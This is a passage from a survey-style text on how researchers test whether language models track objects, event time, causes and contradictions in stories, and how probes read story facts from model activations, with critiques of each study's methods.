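Code training helped both models, and it helped the larger one most after several operations. It did little for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent gain, which suggests that not all structured text helps. However, Code Llama had trained on 500 billion more tokens than the model it started from, and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion more, while some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the kind of training from the effect of the amount.

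The same experiments show that an overall score can mislead. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama got 28.7% of all questions right, against 21.1% for the random baseline, but it was copying the opening description rather than tracking objects. It scored 97.9% on boxes that nothing had happened to and 0.7% on boxes with one change.

### Stories in place of boxes

Drożdż and Heilbron object that the box task is closer to running a program than to reading, and that nobody had compared models with people. They generated short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Sophia puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there, and moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. The question is where one of the objects is now. The stories have five levels of complexity, from a single object that stays in one place to four objects spread over four places.

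Forty-eight people recruited online did the first four levels. They had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. For half the stories they typed the object's location, and for the other half they chose between two options. Accuracy fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth for typed answers, and from 89.0% to 76.0% for choices. These averages leave out anyone who scored below 50% on a task (seven people for typed answers and five for choices), so they may slightly overstate human accuracy.

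More complex stories are also longer, so people might do worse on them only because they read about the object longer ago. To check, Drożdż and Heilbron varied which object they asked about. Its position in the story had no significant effect (p = 0.10), but complexity still did. Each extra level cut the odds of a correct answer by roughly a third or more, depending on the analysis.

To give models an equivalent of choosing between two options, the researchers gave them a story with two possible endings. The character later picks up the object from the right place in one ending and from a wrong place in the other. A model was correct if it gave the right ending a higher probability. In Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, Pythia reaches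 human accuracy at 410 million parameters.

Larger OLMo 2 models also scored higher, and their scores fell less as the stories became more complex. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 18 points lower on the hardest stories than on the easiest, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 7 points lower. But the 32-billion-parameter base model did worse than the 13-billion one, possibly because its developers had trained it differently. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, scored near 100% at every level of complexity.

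Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, raised the accuracy of OLMo 2's generated answers by as much as 52.4 points. It didn't improve accuracy on the probability comparisons, which at 1 billion parameters fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. So a base model may fail to state where the key is and still assign a higher probability to the ending that has it in the right place. Instruction tuning had mostly taught the model to answer questions, but a researcher who looked only at generated answers would conclude that it had taught the model to track objects.

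The models might also have relied on knowing which objects are usually found in which containers, such as keys in boxes. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "rint" and with absurd choices such as "cathedral" or "justice". Accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its original level.

### Is looking up the last mention enough?

Kim and colleagues found robust tracking in a 13-billion-parameter model with extra code training. Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level performance in a Pythia model about thirty times smaller, trained mostly on ordinary text. They think scale and extra code training had seemed necessary because the earlier task was formulaic, not because entity tracking itself requires them. That may be partly right, but Pythia's training data included some code, so their results don't show that a model can learn to track entities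 without it.

The box task also requires a model to track more than the story test does. Listing what is in Box 1 depends on every object that was ever in it or moved into it, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, whereas the story test only requires tracking the key. The story test is also easier to guess correctly. A random choice between two endings is right half the time, while the random baseline on the box task is right less than a fifth of the time once anything has changed. The 410-million-parameter result therefore doesn't show that a small model could have done the box task if it had been phrased as a story.

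A more serious problem is that a simple rule gives the right answer in every example story that Drożdż and Heilbron print. The rule is to find the last sentence about a change that names the object, and take the last place in that sentence. If Sophia last "moved the key from the blue basket to the modern box", the rule gives the box, and the rest of the story doesn't matter. The rule works equally well when the object has an invented name, such as "rint". It also works when the questions ask about different objects, because each object has its own last sentence.

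The small models' drop in accuracy as complexity rises also doesn't show whether they track objects or look up the answer. It rules out a perfect lookup, which would be equally accurate at every level. But more objects mean more similar sentences to confuse, so an imperfect lookup would get worse with complexity, much as imperfect tracking would.

The endings in the probability test also contain a clue to the right answer. Each one names the place the object comes from and the place it goes next. In one printed example, the story mentions a bag and a box. The right ending moves the wallet from the box to the bag, and the wrong one moves it from the bag to a basket the story never mentions. A model that merely favours words it has already seen would choose correctly. The printed examples have this flaw at the two easiest levels, which supply only 2 of the 11 conditions, so it probably has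 little effect on the overall scores. But it could make small models look more sensitive to complexity than they are.

A better test uses changes that don't name the object. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) includes tasks with and without such changes. In one task, people press switches that turn the lights in certain rooms on or off. To tell whether a room's light is on, the model only has to find the last press that affected that room. In another, one person holds an apple, one holds a banana and one holds nothing, and they repeatedly swap what they hold. A sentence like "Person A swaps hands with Person B" doesn't mention the apple, so the model has to combine the swaps to work out who holds it.

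After four changes, Llama 3 70B scored 86% on the lights and 38% on the swaps when the prompt didn't ask for its reasoning. Chance is about a half for the lights and a third for the swaps. This is consistent with a model that can find the last relevant event but can't combine a series of them. It isn't proof, because the tasks also differ in other ways and each had only 50 scenarios. When the prompt asked for a chain of thought, Llama scored 90% on the swaps. GPT-4o was almost perfect on both tasks.

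Kim and Schuster had already built one such variant of the box task, with operations like "Move contents of Box 1 to Box 2". The same change would work in the stories. If Sophia empties the drawer into the bag, a reader who has kept track knows the scarf is now in the bag, but looking up "scarf" in the text still leads to the drawer.

Until someone runs that version, the results support only the conclusion that the better models meet the weak standard in these stories, where one sentence contains all the facts they need.

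### Choices in building a test

Any one of these controls is easy to add, but each blocks only some of the shortcuts.

| Choice | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Collect both generated answers and probabilities | Mistaking trouble with the answer format for a failure to track, or a preference between endings for success |
| Use invented or improbable objects | Taking a guess from common knowledge for tracking |
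| Ask about objects from different parts of the text | Taking good recall of the latest sentence for tracking |
| Report accuracy for each number of changes | Letting easy, unchanged cases hide failures |
| Ask only about things that have changed | Accepting a copy of the opening description |
| Include changes that don't name the object | Accepting a lookup of its last mention |
| Use the same object name twice, or return a removed object | Accepting a model that deletes an object everywhere |
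| Decide whether to allow a chain of thought | Confusing what a model tracks while reading with what it can work out on paper |
| Repeat the test in several formats | Drawing a general conclusion from one phrasing |

Format can greatly affect scores when models generate their answers. Kim and colleagues noticed that some models left out boxes or didn't follow the requested layout. When they restricted the output to the right layout, Llama 2 70B's score rose from 55.0% to 62.1% without any change to the model.

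Probabilities avoid that problem but need controls of their own. A sentence about a dog's red collar might be likelier after "John owns a dog" than after "John doesn't own a dog" for reasons unrelated to whether the dog exists. For example, one context may simply leave the model less certain about what comes next. In their first experiment, Schuster and Linzen therefore also measured a neutral continuation, "It's not a big deal", which fits both contexts. They calculated

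P(referring) / (P(referring) + P(neutral))

for each context, where P is the probability of the continuation given that context, and checked whether this ratio was higher when the dog existed. With this control, the models looked good on three of the four kinds of sentence. They did worse in the later experiment, with two nouns in each sentence, where a general link between negation and certain continuations no longer helped.

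Adding objects doesn't necessarily make a test harder. Rezaee and colleagues also gave models descriptions of people in a line swapping places, then asked which of two people was to the left of the other. Accuracy didn't fall when the line grew from three people to five. They think this was probably because, with more people, more questions concerned two people who were still in their original order. Questions about pairs whose order had changed were harder, especially for models that did well after a few swaps but failed after many.

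The original box task also can't show whether a model deletes a removed object from every box, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues found signs that models do this, and wrote 300 problems for each of three situations where deleting the object everywhere gives a wrong answer. In the first, a problem describes removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, and the model then answers a question about the box that does. CodeLlama 13B wrongly left the hat out 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49% of the time. These problems might also confuse a person, since removing something from a box it isn't in looks like a mistake by the writer.

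The other two situations are fairer tests because they involve ordinary events in a story. When two boxes each held a pill and one pill was removed, the smaller model also left out the other pill in 56% of cases, and the larger model did so in 27%. When an object was removed and then put into another box, the smaller model left it out 62% of the time and the larger one 1%. Models that do well on the standard box task can still get these events wrong.

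It is also hard to stop some models from reasoning in writing. GPT-4o's responses grew longer as the number of changes rose, even when the prompt didn't request reasoning (a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.91 when it did). Its high scores therefore don't show that it could have answered without writing out its reasoning first. To test what a model represents while it reads, researchers have to restrict the response to the answer itself or use the model's probabilities.

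### Leading models in 2026

The tidying stories are too easy to use for ranking the leading models of 2026, since open models from 2024 already answered nearly all of them correctly. Longer texts and different ways of combining updates can make the test harder. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses both in StateBench, a set of problems sorted by mathematical structure.

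The easier classes, which mathematicians call R-trivial and aperiodic, include systems where a new event overrides the old state, such as a switch that always turns a light on. The harder "soluble" class includes systems where the answer depends on how many events occurred. For example, if a switch reverses the light with each press, the light's final state depends on whether the number of presses was odd or even. The most general class also includes arbitrary rearrangements of five or more objects.

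Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, did well on the two easier classes but scored no better than chance on the two harder ones when the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Box problems belong with the easier classes when every operation names the object and its destination, because each new operation on an object overrides the last. A model could therefore score near-perfectly on these problems and still fail completely on a long series of swaps.

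Performance on shorter tasks has improved a lot. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models versions of laboratory tasks for rodents. One is the radial arm maze, where an animal looking for food has to remember which arms it has already visited. The best open model solved it 10% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 90%, and Claude Opus 4.7 100%. These results make it unlikely that the standard language model design prevents this kind of tracking.

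These models handle most stories well, since a writer who wants readers to know where something is will usually say so. A long record of an AI agent's work is more likely to contain the difficult cases. If an agent toggles a setting hundreds of times, or repeatedly swaps file names, no single line of the record shows the current state.

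## Testing whether a model tracks time, causes and contradictions in stories

Besides keeping track of objects, a reader following a story has to know whether an event is still going on, what caused it, and whether it fits the earlier text. Most tests of these abilities reuse or imitate stories that psychologists and linguists wrote for people, so models' results can often be compared with human results.

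### Is the event still going on?

"Rob washed the dishes" presents the washing as complete, while "Rob was washing the dishes" presents it as under way and doesn't mention an end. Linguists call this a difference in grammatical aspect, and it affects which later events Rob could have caused. If he is still at the sink when the story turns to someone else, he could drop a plate, but if he has finished, only the clean dishes remain in the situation.

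de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, tested models on 16 stories built around this difference. In one, Rob either washed or was washing the dishes. Alisha then waters the plants and starts arranging flowers in a vase. After a few sentences about her bad day, "Suddenly there was a loud noise." Human readers blame Rob's dishes more often if he "was washing" them.

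The researchers tested seven models: small and large versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, plus GPT-4o. They used 30 variants of each prompt, with different wording and layout. In the most basic test, models had to judge whether an event had reached its result. A model read that Lena ran, or was running, down the stairs, then labelled the statement "Lena downstairs" or "Lena not downstairs" as "true", "false", "both" or "can't decide".

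| Verb in the story | Statement | Answer counted as right | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ran | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| ran | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
| was running | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |
| was running | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |

The models did about as well as people on completed events and much worse on ongoing ones. They also did badly on the ongoing events without the surrounding story, so the story didn't cause the errors.

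The scoring is stricter than the language justifies. "Lena was running down the stairs" doesn't imply that she never arrived, and by the end of the story she probably has. "Can't decide" is a reasonable answer, but it counted as wrong. This may be why people scored only 61% and 71%. It can't explain the whole gap between people and models, because both judged the same kind of statement.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, used a fairer scoring rule. They asked seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether "The carpenter was building a gazebo" implies that the carpenter built a gazebo, and counted "unknown" as correct. On items like this, six models answered "true" at least 94% of the time, and Qwen2.5 did so 53% of the time. Other items ruled out completion, for example by adding that a storm destroyed the frame before the roof was on.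 The models still answered "true" to between 46% and 75% of these.

Explaining the rule in the prompt helped some models, but it could also make them reject valid inferences. Qwen2.5's wrong "true" answers about unfinished projects fell from 53% to 9%, but its accuracy on valid inferences like "the boy was running, so the boy ran" fell from 97% to 72%. Ma and Miyao also found that the models' internal representations often distinguished "was building" from "built", so the models had information about the verb form that their answers didn't reflect.

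de Langis and colleagues also tested whether the ongoing event stays available later in the story. They gave the models a word with missing letters, which a noun from Rob's sentence would complete. Immediately after that sentence, the models' responses roughly resembled people's. After the loud noise, they produced the noun 33% less often on average, and the verb form made less difference. de Langis and colleagues argue that a reader with a situation model would have kept the event in focus.

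That conclusion is too strong, since a language model can still use Rob's sentence later in the story. Asking "Why was there a loud noise?" is a better test because it makes that sentence relevant. The models named Rob's washing more often when it was ongoing, and the larger models came closer to human rates, though most still fell short. So the larger models can use the verb form when a question calls for it, which is what the weak standard requires. But no model did well on all three tests. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, came close to human performance on the causal question but not on the other two tests.

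### Causes that the text leaves out

Stories leave out many causes because readers can supply them. Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, wrote 21 stories about everyday activities to test whether models can supply them too. One story, about Anne baking a cake, has three versions: she gets out the cake decorations, she realises that she doesn't have any, or the text doesn't mention decorations. About 70 words later, she adds star-shaped sprinkles.

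The researchers timed 251 people as they read three stories each. People read the sentence about the sprinkles more slowly when Anne had no decorations. When the text didn't mention decorations, they read it about as fast as when she had got them out, presumably because they know how people decorate cakes.

Hong and colleagues then measured surprisal in 20 models, from the original GPT to GPT-3.5. Several of the largest models had higher surprisal at the sprinkles when Anne had no decorations than when she had got them out, while most of the smaller models showed no reliable difference. But none of the models behaved like people when the text didn't mention the decorations. All of them had higher surprisal than when Anne had got the decorations out. None had reliably lower surprisal than when she had none, and one GPT-3 model, curie, had higher surprisal.

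Hong and colleagues conclude that the models don't use their knowledge of everyday routines as people do. This comparison deserves less weight, because a word can be hard to predict and still fit easily once it appears. Many cakes have no sprinkles, so a reader with a good situation model wouldn't predict star-shaped ones. The sentence saying that Anne has no cake decorations also contains the words "cake decorations", which may make "sprinkles" more likely.

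Hong and colleagues got a better result by asking a later version of GPT-3.5 directly whether cake decorations were available to Anne. They asked both right after the relevant sentence and just before the sprinkles were mentioned, and the model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. It could therefore report the relevant fact after dozens of intervening words, even though the surprisal of models in its family didn't follow the human pattern. An older GPT-3 model did badly when the text said that something was missing, which suggests that it had trouble with negation.

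Other work also suggests that wording influences models more than it does people. Sagi (2024), in *Large Language Models and Human Discourse Processing*, gave models two tasks that required working out who a pronoun referred to. The models did reasonably well, but relied more than people on patterns in language and less on knowledge of causes.

### Who or what a pronoun can refer to

A story can continue "He dreamed of the harvest" after "A farmer worked in the field", but not after "Every farmer worked in the field", because then "he" has no particular farmer to refer to. Linguists call this anaphora accessibility. Like the earlier sentences about John's dog, these examples test whether a model represents what a text has introduced.

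*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with people. It tested the models using the probabilities they assigned and asked people to choose between two sentences. The Llama models got the contrast between "a farmer" and "every farmer" right about 75% of the time, while people almost always did.

The models had more trouble with negation. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" means that he owned one, so the text can continue "It was away on the meadow". Three of the models struggled to give this continuation a higher probability there than after "The farmer didn't own a cow". Zhu and colleagues then added "in fact" to the start of the continuation, which doesn't affect whether the cow exists and hardly changed people's preferences. Most models then handled the double negation correctly, but all six gave the continuation a higher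 probability after "The farmer didn't own a cow" than after "The farmer owned a cow".

"In fact" often introduces a correction, so it sounds odd after a plain statement that the farmer owned a cow. The probabilities may reflect this oddness more than whether the model represents a cow.

Linguistic theory isn't a safe substitute for human data here. It rules out continuations such as "He also feeds it" after "If John owns a donkey, he beats it", but people liked such continuations better there than after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it". The models followed the theory instead.

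### The vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger

The contradiction paradigm needs little adaptation for language models. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of stories, 18 from a study of human readers and seven that the researchers wrote with help from the language model Claude. One pair is about Mary's cheeseburger, and in the coherent version she isn't a vegetarian and never worries about her diet.

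All six models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the earlier passage. The researchers also trained probes to tell the two versions apart from the models' activations at the end of either the critical sentence or the story. Finally, they asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, again with 30 variants of the prompt.

| Model | Probe accuracy at the critical sentence | Probe accuracy at the end of the story | Mean rating, coherent version | Mean rating, contradictory version |
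|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

A probe that guessed would score 50%. The probes did well at the critical sentence but much worse by the end of the story, especially for the small models. Most models' ratings barely separated the two versions. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with Qwen3 8B some way behind. Asking for a true-or-false answer on whether the story was coherent didn't help. Chain of thought didn't reliably help the two reasoning models, R1-Distill and Qwen3, either. In one case, Qwen3 flagged as odd that a character exercised before and after his walks, which was not a contradiction.

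de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely on learned expectations about stories rather than on a situation model. The falling probe accuracy could mean that the models lose track of the contradiction. But the researchers allow for another explanation. The information may remain in the activations at the critical sentence, where attention can retrieve it, without the model copying it to later tokens. A probe at the last token would then miss it.

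They note that Llama 3.1 70B had both the joint-best probe accuracy at the end of the story and the clearest ratings, which fits the idea that losing the information caused the poor ratings. The other models fit this idea less well. Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe accuracy, but its ratings separated the versions less than those of Qwen3 8B, whose probe accuracy was only 63%. A probe at the end of the rating question, rather than the end of the story, would show whether the model retrieves the contradiction when it rates the story.

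The ratings are also hard to interpret. A story with one inconsistent sentence might deserve a 6 out of 7, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses a more direct prompt, in which the model must say whether a story contains a continuity error and, if so, quote both conflicting passages. Researchers can then check whether the model found the actual contradiction.

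### Surprise or contradiction?

The case for learned expectations rests partly on a comparison of two kinds of conflict. In some stories, an event clashes with the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert. In others, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. Probes detected the clashes with setting more accurately, and these clashes also produced a larger difference in perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, derived from average surprisal). A model can use general knowledge about deserts to identify the rainstorm as unlikely, but it can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

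The perplexity evidence is weaker than it looks. An earlier version of the paper, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), gives the averages for the 18 original pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, a contradiction raised perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7 in the character stories and from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories. The absolute increase was larger in the setting stories, but perplexity roughly doubled in both. The proportional increase was larger for setting stories in four of the six models and for character stories in the other two.

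The comparison with people is also incomplete, because the researchers had too little data to test how much a contradiction slowed human readers in each kind of story. Readers took about as long over the critical sentences in both kinds (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds), but those times don't measure the slowdown.

A further experiment separated contradictory events from merely unexpected ones. The researchers revised the contradictory stories to explain that Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The cheeseburger may still be surprising after the talk of vegetarianism, but it no longer contradicts anything in the story.

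| Versions the probe had to tell apart | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Contradictory and coherent | 80–92% |
| Contradictory and explained | 41–64% |
| Coherent and explained | 43–54% |

The probes had difficulty telling contradictory stories from explained ones, which suggests that the activations partly reflect surprise. But if the activations reflected only surprise, the explained stories should have been easy to tell from the coherent ones, and they weren't. The explained stories may fall between the contradictory and coherent ones. That would resemble human reading, since explanations of this kind reduce people's difficulty with the critical sentence without removing it. However, there may have been too few stories for the probes to learn the subtler differences.

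The experiment shows that these models respond to a conflict with an earlier passage, since only that passage differs between the versions. It doesn't establish whether they do so by using a situation model or because the earlier passage makes the later sentence less likely.

### Where one event ends and another begins

Language models can also divide a story into events. In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to copy out three stories and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began. Its boundaries matched the human consensus better than chance. On average, they were also closer to the consensus than an individual person's, although this difference wasn't always significant.

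That comparison makes GPT-3 look better than it was. The researchers measured the share of sentence breaks at which two divisions of a story disagreed. Judging by their figures, one story, "Pieman", had about 94 sentence breaks, of which the consensus marked 19 as event boundaries. Someone who marked no boundaries at all would disagree with the consensus at only 20% of the breaks, but GPT-3 disagreed at 25.5%. People who mark many boundaries therefore score worse on this measure, even if these include the right ones. GPT-3 also marked too many boundaries. It divided another story into 139 events, although the consensus had only 30 boundaries. Asking for "long" events reduced the number to 76.

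*Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using correlations. It compares where 20 readers, GPT-4 and Llama 3 placed event boundaries in three passages from a memoir. With GPT-4 set to give less random output, the readers' boundaries agreed more with GPT-4's than with other readers'. Llama 3 didn't reach that level of agreement.

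Agreement on boundaries doesn't show that a model has a situation model, because the text often signals where they are. In the cellar story, "An hour later Sam was mopping the kitchen floor" contains a time phrase, a new name and a new room. A model could start a new line there without representing that the box is empty or why the floor is wet. Starting a new line also resembles starting a paragraph, which is common in training text. The models could also use the text that came next when placing a boundary.

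A more informative test is to have models label what each part of a story does. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) compared models' labels with people's, using a chance-corrected agreement score with a maximum of 1. Agreement averaged 0.93 for time and 0.81 for outcomes, but only 0.61 for characters' goals, 0.50 for the events that set a story in motion and 0.45 for characters' attempts to reach their goals. Models matched people best on information that a text often states outright, and worst on elements that tend to depend on causes and intentions.

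Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert and three recent models divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, such as "disruption" or "return". Both placed boundaries fairly consistently when they repeated the task. The expert's labels changed much more between attempts than the models' did, but the expert waited weeks or months between attempts and the models didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 tended to use a similar order of functions in all three myths, which could come from a general schema for myths rather than a model of each story. Shvets warns that stable structure is not evidence of understanding.

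### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now old:

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | GPT to GPT-3.5, Vicuna and others | 2018–2023 |
| Michelmann and colleagues | GPT-3 | 2022 |
| Panela and colleagues | GPT-4, Llama 3 | 2023–2024 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, two GPT base models | 2023–2024 |
| Ma and Miyao | Seven open models with 7–9 billion parameters | 2023–2024 |
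| de Langis and colleagues, on verb forms | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, GPT-4o | 2024 |
| de Langis and colleagues, on contradictions | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, R1-Distill, Qwen3 | 2024–2025 |
| Shvets | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max | 2026 |

No one seems to have repeated the experiments on verb forms, missing causes or the vegetarian with the leading models of 2026. Outside researchers can't probe most of these models, but anyone could repeat the questions about Lena, the loud noise and Anne's decorations, or ask a model to quote the two passages that conflict. Larger models did better on several of these tests, so the low scores of small models from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

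*When Stories Evolve* (2026) had models continue stories over 20 steps and recorded the contradictions. Conflicts about time were the most common type among the contradictions that the researchers could classify. In the group of frontier models, 56% of the contradictions found by step 20 appeared only after step 10, compared with 37% in the Qwen group. A short test can therefore miss many of the errors, although the percentages don't measure how often the models contradicted themselves. Writing a long story is also harder than answering a question about one, because nothing prompts the model to check a new sentence against what it wrote earlier.

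## Reading the described situation from a model's internal activations

A model's activations can contain information about a story that its answers don't reflect, such as the difference between "was building" and "built". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the story from those activations. If it succeeds on stories it wasn't trained on, something in the activations correlates with the fact, and most of the work in a probing study is finding out what.

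### Setting up a probe

The best facts to probe for are those the text implies but doesn't state, because a probe for a stated fact may only detect the words. In the cellar story, "the box is empty" is therefore a better choice than "the box is on the shelf". Labels are more reliable when a program generates the texts, since the program tracks the true state at every point. Jin and Rinard (2024) go further in *Latent Causal Probing* and argue for writing down a causal model of how the texts arise. The researcher then knows exactly which hidden facts influence the text and can draw stronger conclusions from a probe's accuracy.

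Researchers also have to choose which token and layer to probe. To check whether a model represents the box as empty, they have to probe the activations at a token after Nora takes the torch out. The result may also depend on whether that token comes before or after a question about the box, since the model may work out the answer only when asked. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, and the middle layers often work best. They should choose the layer on one set of stories and report accuracy on another, because the highest accuracy among 40 layers will be partly due to luck.

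For a fact with two possible values, a linear probe calculates

P(empty | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen token and layer, w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a single number. To compute w·h, multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. If w·h + b is 0, the probe gives a 50% chance that the box is empty, and if it is 2, the probe gives 88%. Training adjusts w and b but leaves the language model unchanged. With more than two labels, each label has its own weights, and the probe picks the label with the highest score.

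Researchers use a linear probe because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. If the activations held only a list of the events so far, a powerful classifier could work out the contents of the box from that list, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the language model had done so.

Activations often contain thousands of numbers per token, and a linear probe trained on fewer examples than that can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Researchers should therefore judge a probe only by its accuracy on new texts, holding out whole stories or, better, whole sentence templates. If tokens from one story appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may rely on features specific to that story.

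### How a useless probe can look accurate

Suppose the held-out stories contain 1,000 boxes, of which 100 are empty. One probe ignores the activations and always answers "not empty". Another correctly classifies 85% of the non-empty boxes and 80% of the empty ones.

| Probe | Full boxes right (of 900) | Empty boxes right (of 100) | Accuracy | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not empty" | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
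| Reads the activations | 765 | 80 | 84.5% | 82.5% |

Ordinary accuracy ranks the useless probe first. Averaging the rates for each label, known as balanced accuracy, puts them in the right order.

The same problem affects *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the dimensions that human readers track. The study probed BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, using 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. Each token was labelled as time, space, causality, character or "others". The probe was right 94% of the time, against 47% for a probe given random numbers in place of activations. But always answering "others" would have been right 70% of the time. The random-number probe scored lower because the training gave extra weight to rare labels.

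The scores for each label are more informative. The probe found 97% of the character tokens, 80% of the time tokens and 66% of the space tokens. It also found 75% of the causality tokens, but that was only six out of eight. The chapters had only 25 causality tokens in all, and 17 of them were the words "for" or "therefore".

Bei and colleagues split the tokens at random, so the same names and pronouns appeared in the training and test sets. About 60% of the character tokens were pronouns, and the researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare BERT with a classifier that knows only parts of speech. The labels also mark only kinds of words. A reader needs to know that Netherfield is a place and Mr. Bennet a person, but a situation model also has to represent where Mr. Bennet is. One could probe for this by labeling each token with his current location.

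A control task would have been a stricter comparison than random numbers. In this method, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in 2019, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For example, every "he" might be labelled "time" and every "for" might be labelled "character". A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so if it does nearly as well on them as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Random numbers don't test for memorising because they differ each time "he" appears, which leaves the probe nothing to memorise.

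### Beakers and board positions

The beaker study that Kim and Schuster reanalysed was an early attempt to probe for facts the text doesn't state. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave the models BART and T5 the starting contents of seven beakers and a series of instructions. Their probe predicted a beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that described it at the start. Unlike most current language models, the part of BART and T5 that encodes the text reads in both directions, so activations at early words can reflect later events.

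| Method | Beakers right |
|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% |
| Give the most common final contents | 32.4% |

The probes beat the untrained network by only about ten points. They got all seven beakers right in 7.6% of cases for BART and 14.3% for T5. Kim and Schuster later showed that nearly all the correct predictions were for beakers that were empty or hadn't changed. The original error analysis, which covers BART, fits this. The probe got 13% of the unchanged beakers and 45% of the changed ones wrong, and every wrong prediction was either "empty" or the beaker's original contents. So the probe seems to have done little more than choose between these two easy answers.

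BART's activations may have held more information than the linear probe could extract. When Li, Nye and Andreas trained a full text decoder on them, it got every beaker right 53.5% of the time. A decoder that powerful might track some of the changes to the beakers itself, but it got nothing right when they gave it an untrained network's activations.

In a second test, based on a text adventure game, the probes got about 95% of objects completely right, compared with 82% for guessing the most common state. But they did almost as well when they had to predict facts about one object from the words for another, so the information about an object wasn't stored only with the words for that object.

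The evidence from board games is much clearer. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, such as "C4", and the model was never given a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. For another copy, trained without games that opened on one of the four possible squares, the rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result. Researchers usually call what such a model learns a "world model", but a representation of the current board position is closer to a situation model.

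A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than it did on an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. When they changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher labelled a fact differently from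 how the model represents it.

These results don't carry over directly to stories. The Othello model was trained only on Othello, using millions of games, and it is hard to predict legal moves without tracking the position. A model can predict most ordinary text quite well without tracking where everyone's possessions are.

### Which attribute belongs to whom

A researcher can train a probe for each square on a board because the set of squares is fixed, but a story can pair any person with any place or job, which creates too many combinations to train a probe for each. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) instead probed for the parts of a proposition and then joined them. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their method should recover that Greg works as a nurse and Laura as a physicist.

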